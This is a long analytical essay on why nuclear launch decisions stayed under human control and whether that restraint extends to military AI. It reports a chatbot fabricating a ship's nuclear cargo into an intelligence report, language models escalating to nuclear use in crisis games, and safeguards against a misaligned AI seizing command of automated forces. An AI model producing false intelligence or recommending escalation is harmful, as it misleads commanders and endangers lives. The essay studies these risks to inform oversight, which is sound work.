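What leaders gave up by keeping the decision is hard to observe, but experiments have measured one possible advantage of delegating it, more effective threats. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the published version of the study discussed in the second section, gave British respondents a scenario set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Putin announces that he will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

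In one version, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems launch automatically when its sensors detect the NATO action. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order, and the second adds that the automatic system is switched on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO went ahead, and said whether they would support Britain taking part.

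The first survey questioned 800 members of the public in September 2023. In February 2024, a second sample of about 1,060 people read milder wording that no longer specified whether Putin or a computer made the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament also read the milder wording, but each saw both versions, in random order.

| Sample | Chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for defying it | Chance of accidental nuclear use |
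|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 members of parliament | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without (not significant) | About 9 points lower with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without (not significant) |

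The politicians were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, although they did not think the machine more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to give voters as a reason for backing down.

The 2025 version of the study also reports reactions to a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved the politicians 0.39 points further towards backing down on a seven-point scale than the vaguer warning did. Automation added another 0.18. About two thirds of the total effect therefore came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without giving up control. Explicit threats also had the drawback of making the public keener on military spending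 and less keen on nuclear disarmament, though automating the threat did not measurably add to either effect.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest". It also acknowledges that a real leader would have to convince the enemy that the machine existed and was on, a difficulty the scenario removed. The leader would be unlikely to show anyone the source code, and other governments would suspect a bluff because bluffing would be cheaper and safer. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a doubtful claim might have some effect.

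States already had a way to make nuclear threats believable without automating the launch decision. Weiner (2023) describes how American strategists relied on what Thomas Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance." A leader does not have to promise to start a suicidal war, because a confrontation might escalate whatever he wants. Human fallibility thus provided some of the credibility that a machine would have added.

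These results suggest that leaders gave up only a small advantage in making threats, so they could have done so without a strong commitment to principle. But the experiments cover one crisis and one country, and they test a threat made in support of an invasion. The Soviet design was meant to deter an attack on the state's own leaders, and the experiments do not measure how much an automatic trigger would deter such an attack.

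### Where the explanations disagree

Because several of the explanations fit the same past, they are easier to tell apart by what each implies if conditions change.

| If this was the main reason | Sensors become nearly perfect | Forces become vulnerable | A rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sensors | Automation becomes likely | No automation until the sensors improve | No automation, since the state's own sensors are no better |
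| Principle | No change | No change | No change, apart from protests |
| Power | No change, as leaders use the better data themselves | Automation at most for the case where the leader is dead | Leaders keep the decision, and may bluff |
| Substitutes | Little change | Automation becomes likely if no other remedy works | No change while enough weapons would survive |
| No test | Little change | Planners' fears grow, and automation with them | Some imitation, and much more if the rival then wins a war |

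Cases from the past already count against some of these explanations as sufficient on their own:

- **The launch-under-attack option of 1979.** The United States put it into the war plan and kept it there after Odom had warned about the sensors. This weakens the sensor explanation, because officials accepted the risk of a false alarm as long as the president decided. It supports both power and principle.
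- **Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders.** He gave away the decision for cases in which nobody could reach him. This weakens power and supports substitutes.
- **Akhromeyev's rejection of the automatic trigger.** The trigger would have worked only once the leaders were dead or cut off, so power explains little here. Principle does not do much better, because a senior party official had approved the design. The fear of accidents fits best, and General Danilevich gave danger and unreliability as the reasons for abandoning such systems.
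- **The Pentagon study of 1981.** It found the command system too slow to answer a submarine attack, yet the government improved its communications instead of automating the launch. This weakens substitutes as a complete explanation, since those of the time were clearly inadequate.
- **China's stored warheads.** China kept a small force that was slow to fire and put its warheads under separate custody. This supports power, and it weakens any claim that a weak arsenal must lead to automation.
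- **The disclosure of Perimeter in 1993.** The United States did not copy it. This counts slightly against imitation, but the Soviet Union had already dissolved, so there was little pressure to respond.

A combination of explanations fits the cases best. Leaders wanted to avoid an accidental war and keep their options open, and affordable substitutes let them do both. Principle probably helped, but it is hard to find a case where it alone was decisive.

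If this is right, the main thing to watch is whether nuclear forces become more vulnerable. CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) warns that promises of human control depend on time and circumstance. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI could find submarines and mobile missiles, but they also cite James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat even a superintelligent system. Some states would face more pressure to automate than others. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Schwartz and Horowitz say a state might be tempted to automate if it fears a decapitation strike, fears a rapid conventional defeat, or is already losing a conventional war. They recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats, and think such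 forces would also reduce the temptation to automate for defence.

### Did rivalry take everything except the last step?

A critic could argue that the pressure for speed did lead to automation. Machines took over detection, tracking, communications and much of the launch, and a person now approves what they have prepared. On this view, the human decision is a minor leftover.

Rivalry did spread automation, but the launch decision, which stayed with humans, was the step where planners could have saved the most time. In Korobushin's timetable, deliberation took up 91 percent of the time after radar confirmation. If speed had been the overriding concern, planners would have cut deliberation first. Instead, they shortened the missiles' preparation and preserved the leaders' time to deliberate.

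During the false alarms, officers rejected what their computers displayed, so the human decision was more than a formality. It could become one if people receive only a final conclusion and have no time to question it. The critic is therefore right that human approval by itself proves little.

Rivalry may also have favoured human control. A state whose machine started a nuclear war by mistake would probably have destroyed itself along with its rival. Planners who foresaw this had a competitive reason to be careful, and their caution need not mean that selection had failed. No state has been destroyed this way, so this pressure was as hypothetical as the pressure for speed.

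### Luck and thin archives

The objection that the record owes much to luck is harder to answer, because human control did not always rest on good information. According to War on the Rocks, the CIA had evidence in 1962 that a ship had carried nuclear warheads to Cuba, but analysts did not piece it together until January 1963. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing the warheads were there.

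Podvig's account of the Soviet false alarms gives luck a smaller role. He doubts that everything depended on Stanislav Petrov in 1983, and he credits lasting features of the system. Procedure did not require a launch on warning, officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and they knew their equipment was unreliable. These features can still disappear. Better equipment would give officers less reason to doubt an alarm, and during a long crisis their expectation about how war would start would no longer make them doubt one.

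The refusal to automate may itself have been a close thing. Perimeter's automatic trigger had two senior approvals before Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of one general, and another chief of staff might have decided differently. The number of nuclear states is also too small to prove much. Suppose that each of the nine had an independent one in ten chance of automating the launch at some point. The chance that none of them would have done so is

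0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

If nine states decided independently and each had a 28 percent chance of automating the launch decision, all nine would still refrain about one time in twenty. But the states watched and influenced each other, so they provide less evidence than nine independent cases would.

Gaps in the archives are another reason for doubt. Podvig writes that there are almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents, and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light. There is less reason for confidence about secret launch arrangements, because many people witness a false alarm, but only a handful of designers and officers might know about a switch in a bunker. Outsiders know even less about Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

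The record cannot show that restraint was stable, but as far as anyone knows, nuclear powers kept the launch decision in human hands through several changes that might have ended the practice, including fast missiles, the tension of the early 1980s and cheap computing. Luck is also a poor argument for automation, because a machine would have faced the same false alarms and its designers would have had to foresee each one. The five explanations disagree most about what a government would do if it trusted its sensors, expected to lose its forces and faced a rival with a proven automatic system, but no known case combines all three conditions.

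## Whether nuclear restraint carries over to other decisions

Nuclear powers may never have to choose under all three conditions at once, but governments routinely hand other decisions to machines. In 2026 the American armed forces used AI to help choose targets in a war, and nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The nuclear record is useful for judging such decisions only to the extent that they resemble the decision to launch.

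### What made a launch unusual

Five features of the launch decision helped keep it in human hands. It is rare, and no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so a human can make every such decision and automation would save no labour. Nobody can call a missile back once it is launched. A mistake could kill millions, so avoiding one justifies a lot of expense. The decision happens at a single point, so a law, a promise or a coded lock can apply to it. And states under time pressure could buy submarines, harder silos and backup command posts instead of speeding up the decision.

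The scores below are rough judgements, but they show how few other decisions share all five features.

| Decision | Rare | Irreversible | Catastrophic if mistaken | Made at one visible point | Substitutes for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship and missile defence | Only in peacetime | Yes | Seldom | Partly, when someone chooses the mode | Few |
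| Drone targeting | No | Yes, for the people killed | Seldom | No | Some |
| Cyber response | No | Counterattacks often, blocking seldom | Possibly | No | For counterattacks |
| Intelligence assessment | No | Not until someone acts on it | Possibly | No | Usually |
| Benefits and policing | No | Sometimes | Not singly, but errors add up | No | Usually no hurry |

The rarity of launch decisions probably matters more than it seems to. A human check on a nuclear launch takes a few minutes of a president's time. An office that handles a million benefit claims a year, at ten minutes per check, needs about 100 full-time staff just for the checks. It has a reason to automate even if it has no rival and no deadline. From 2016 Australia's government replaced much of the human checking of welfare payments with a program that averaged people's yearly income and sent out debt notices. The government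 pursued hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The motive was to save money, so allowing more time for decisions would not have removed the pressure to automate.

In cyber defence, containing an attack and retaliating for it need different treatment. Software can cut an infected computer off from a network within seconds, and an administrator can reconnect it if the alarm was false. Retaliation can wait until someone has identified the attacker. Strategic Air Command similarly sent bombers up on warning but kept the order to attack for later.

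### Missile defence, where machines do fire

Ships have far less time than presidents. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it comes over the horizon, at a distance of roughly

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres

A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers it in about 30. In that time the crew has to identify the missile and fire an interceptor early enough to reach it.

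The American navy's Aegis system and the army's Patriot have automatic modes. A captain who expects an attack can set Aegis to fire at anything that meets criteria chosen beforehand, unless someone stops it. This arrangement keeps a person on the loop and counts as conditional automation on the scale used for the nuclear cases. Navies accepted roughly the same arrangement for ships that Marshal Akhromeyev refused for Perimeter.

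Nuclear powers had good reasons to treat ship defense differently from nuclear launch. A ship cannot wait until after a hit to defend itself, and an interceptor fired by mistake destroys one object rather than a country. Crews can also test the system against real targets flying at real speeds, whereas nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. The argument from rivalry is fairly strong for ship defense, because speed decides who survives and little can substitute for it.

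Requiring a person to approve each shot has not prevented disasters. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake, approving shots because they trusted a system that was wrong.

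### Shields in space

In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defense against Soviet missiles that would be based partly in space. The best time to hit a long-range missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads, but that phase lasts only about three to five minutes. In that time sensors have to detect the missile and an interceptor has to reach it, which leaves almost no time to consult the president.

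At a Senate hearing in April 1984, administration witnesses acknowledged that such a defence might leave no time for a presidential decision. Supporters of the programme described the human role more broadly. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* explains that the computer system would collect sensor data, direct weapons to their targets, work out which missiles had survived the first round, and give human commanders the means to manage the system as a whole. But a commander could manage the system without approving any shots, perhaps only switching it on at the start of a crisis, so the dispute was partly about whether that was enough human control.

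David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, arguing that nobody could trust software that had to work the first time in a war its designers could not reproduce. Other panel members thought a loosely coordinated design would make the software feasible. Michael Horowitz later raised an objection similar to Parnas's against an American dead hand.

However, mistakenly firing an interceptor would do less harm than mistakenly launching a nuclear missile. If a space-based interceptor had destroyed the Norwegian research rocket in 1995, Norway would have lost an experiment. Switching on the whole shield during a crisis would be more dangerous. A shield works best against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles, so an enemy might see the activation as preparation for a first strike.

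The timing problem has returned with Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles while their engines were still burning. Better computers can shorten the calculation, but the interceptors must still reach the missiles before the engines burn out. The president could probably take part only by authorising the system before an attack.

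### Targets in the Iran war

The war with Iran in 2026 showed how far AI had already spread into decisions about force. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) takes its figures from earlier press reports. Bloomberg reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, and that the barrage was made possible by the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from the software company Palantir that uses AI. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating links to a March Washington Post report and gives outdated data in the system as the likely cause, though how much Maven contributed is still in question.

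One officer reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have a little over fourteen minutes for each, slightly more than Korobushin's timetable gave Soviet leaders to decide on nuclear war. The planners may have had much longer, because they could have chosen many of the targets before the war. In that case, someone had time to check an old entry but did not, and haste did not cause the strike on the school.

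The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an officer who approves a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that early in the war in Gaza, soldiers often rubber-stamped the choices of Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that as many as one in ten was wrong. At that rate, a thousand approvals would include a hundred mistakes. A reviewer can catch them only with information the machine lacked or time to examine the information it used.

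Palantir responded to the Minab strike with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its intelligence before recommending a target. The upgrades may well prevent another such strike, but they add another check by the machine. When nuclear warning officers rejected the false alarms of 1980, they could check the warnings against a separate source, the direct sensor feeds.

### The report about a Chinese ship

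On 18 September 2026 CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It described an incident from that spring, during the war. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the mistake spread:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
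2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

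CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of them thought the report had "almost started a war", but the US never boarded the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to questions.

People made every formal decision in this sequence and also stopped it, which is some evidence for human control. But the standard format apparently made the chatbot's conclusion look like ordinary analysis, so readers had no obvious reason to question it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs the nuclear war games mentioned earlier, told Keating that bad analysts never asked where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the source.

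Part of the remedy is fairly easy. A report could state which passages came from a model and attach the original intercepts. But Schuler notes that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. Nuclear warning had such a standard because only a few command posts received the data and all belonged to one system.

### A command for autonomous weapons

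Twelve days after the CNN story, Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Quantico marine base. It is meant to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Xinhua also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon wanted to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and had requested $74 billion for drones and defenses against them.

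A four-star officer will lead the new Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. Buying drones faster does not by itself determine which decisions they may make. But the command will make one senior officer responsible for spreading autonomy through all the services, and nobody has a comparable job in nuclear command.

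### Language models as advisers

A language model can influence a decision without making it, as the chatbot did with the Chinese ship. The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts for a study of this technology (NTI, 2025). One concern from the interviews was that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if technology makes the information that person relies on unreliable. Two studies from 2026 tested what models would recommend in a nuclear crisis.

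The models in Payne's 21 crisis games were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the model that had chosen it.

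The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, in 95 percent of the games, but these signals fell far short of using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. The paper's main text attributes both cases to the accident rule, though some footnotes describe them as the model's own choices, so only Gemini's single case was clearly deliberate. Nuclear threats usually failed, with the opponent backing down after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the nuclear level.

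GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. An adviser that seems cautious in ordinary tests could therefore give quite different advice in a crisis. But a deadline in this game meant that the model would lose if it was behind on a certain turn, not that it had less time to think, so the result applies more to leaders who expect to lose their weapons or territory than to leaders who are short of time. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other details. No people played the game, so there are no human results for comparison.

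*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of simpler questions. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Varying which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the stakes expanded these into 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

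The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of these answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike had less effect than the country did, adding at most 8 percentage points.

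GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results are worth comparing. A game lasted about 16 turns on average. If the model had used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its turns, independently of each other, the chance of at least one use in a game would have been

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

It actually did so in 64 percent of its games. Repeated turns therefore explain part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from facing a rival that keeps escalating in a contest somebody has to win. Testing a model with single questions can make it look safer than it would be over a long crisis.

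For anyone who wants a reliable adviser, the benchmark's most worrying result is the models' inconsistency. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not see this inconsistency. He could ask five times and treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement would not prove that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of answers.

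The researchers acknowledge that they had no human answers for comparison, used only English prompts, and offered fixed options that left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, but most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to one of the original options.

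### Torges's three safeguards

If AI spreads through armed forces anyway, the safeguards around nuclear weapons may be easier to copy than the refusal to automate. In his article on military AI command, Torges begins with how human armies limit bad orders. Soldiers nearly always obey, but they can question an order, delay it, or refuse one that is plainly illegal, so a corrupt commander cannot count on all of them. Drones that follow a crewed aircraft have already replaced some of the people who could refuse. A lead drone that divides an objective among a swarm replaces more. In the extreme case, one person commands a fully automated force.

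Whoever gained control of the top of such a system would control the whole force. That could be a hacker, an insider planning a coup, or a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those of the people it serves). Torges proposes three kinds of protection, all based on nuclear practice. The nuclear examples in the table come from the arrangements described in earlier sections.

| Safeguard | What it does for military AI | Nuclear example | Does it serve the commander? |
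|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Makes machines obey only authentic orders | Launch codes and coded locks | Yes |
| Containment | Limits how much of the force one compromised part can reach | A submarine crew can fire only its own missiles | Yes |
| Soundness of command | Requires a second person's agreement, or lets subordinates refuse illegal orders | The Soviet conference before a preliminary command | No, it constrains him |

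Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, because a hacked force is useless to them. The third limits what they can do and usually requires their agreement, so Torges expects them to resist it. The American system fits this expectation, since elaborate codes protect the president's launch order but nobody else has to agree to it. China's may fit too. AI Frontiers notes that under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

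The Soviet conference is a partial exception, which suggests that leaders sometimes accept a check on themselves. They may do so more readily when people who distrust each other already share power.

These safeguards would hamper an army of drones more than a missile force. A missile crew may wait a whole career for one coded order, while a drone needs frequent instructions over links that an enemy is trying to jam. Containment means giving up some of the coordination that made automation attractive. A machine that can refuse illegal orders might also refuse legal ones, or an enemy might trick it into refusing. Commanders would face the always/never dilemma again, with many more weapons and orders.

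### Can restraint be built?

There is a good case that governments can build restraint into other decisions, because they built much of it for nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is inherently irreversible and catastrophic, but governments had to put submarines to sea and centralize the launch decision, and engineers had to invent the coded locks that gave Washington control over its weapons in Europe. Officials could do something similar elsewhere, for instance by requiring a named officer to approve every strike near a school, or by limiting how many targets one team may approve in a day.

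In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that nuclear arms control holds lessons for military AI and that AI researchers should help work out how states could check each other's promises. They give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no such measurement for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network works, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for doing so do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

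They also cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and does not need the same large physical plants. And AI changes so fast that the systems a treaty covers may be obsolete by the time negotiators finish it. They suggest starting with measures that make military AI more transparent without limiting it. Nuclear restraint can also lapse, as it did when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

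Those who regard the nuclear case as an exception can point to leaders' interest in staying in office. AI Frontiers cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". An elected leader who proposed letting AI decide on nuclear war could expect to lose office quickly. That fear does not apply to using a chatbot for an intelligence report, which few voters will ever hear about. The armed forces have also rapidly adopted AI for almost everything except the nuclear decision, as one would expect if that decision is special.

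On present evidence, nuclear restraint looks more like an exception than a practice governments have extended to other decisions. The case for building similar restraint elsewhere is mostly about what they could still do. That case is strongest for decisions officials can make slowly and one at a time, such as whether to board a foreign ship, and weakest for a warship under missile attack, where no procedure can give the crew more time to decide.

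The nuclear decision may not stay separate from the others either. The Pentagon has a strategy to connect sensors and commanders across every service and use AI to organise and analyse the data. According to Fujimoto and Benz, one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A president could then keep sole authority over a launch and still base his order on a report that began with a question to a chatbot, as the report about the Chinese ship did.
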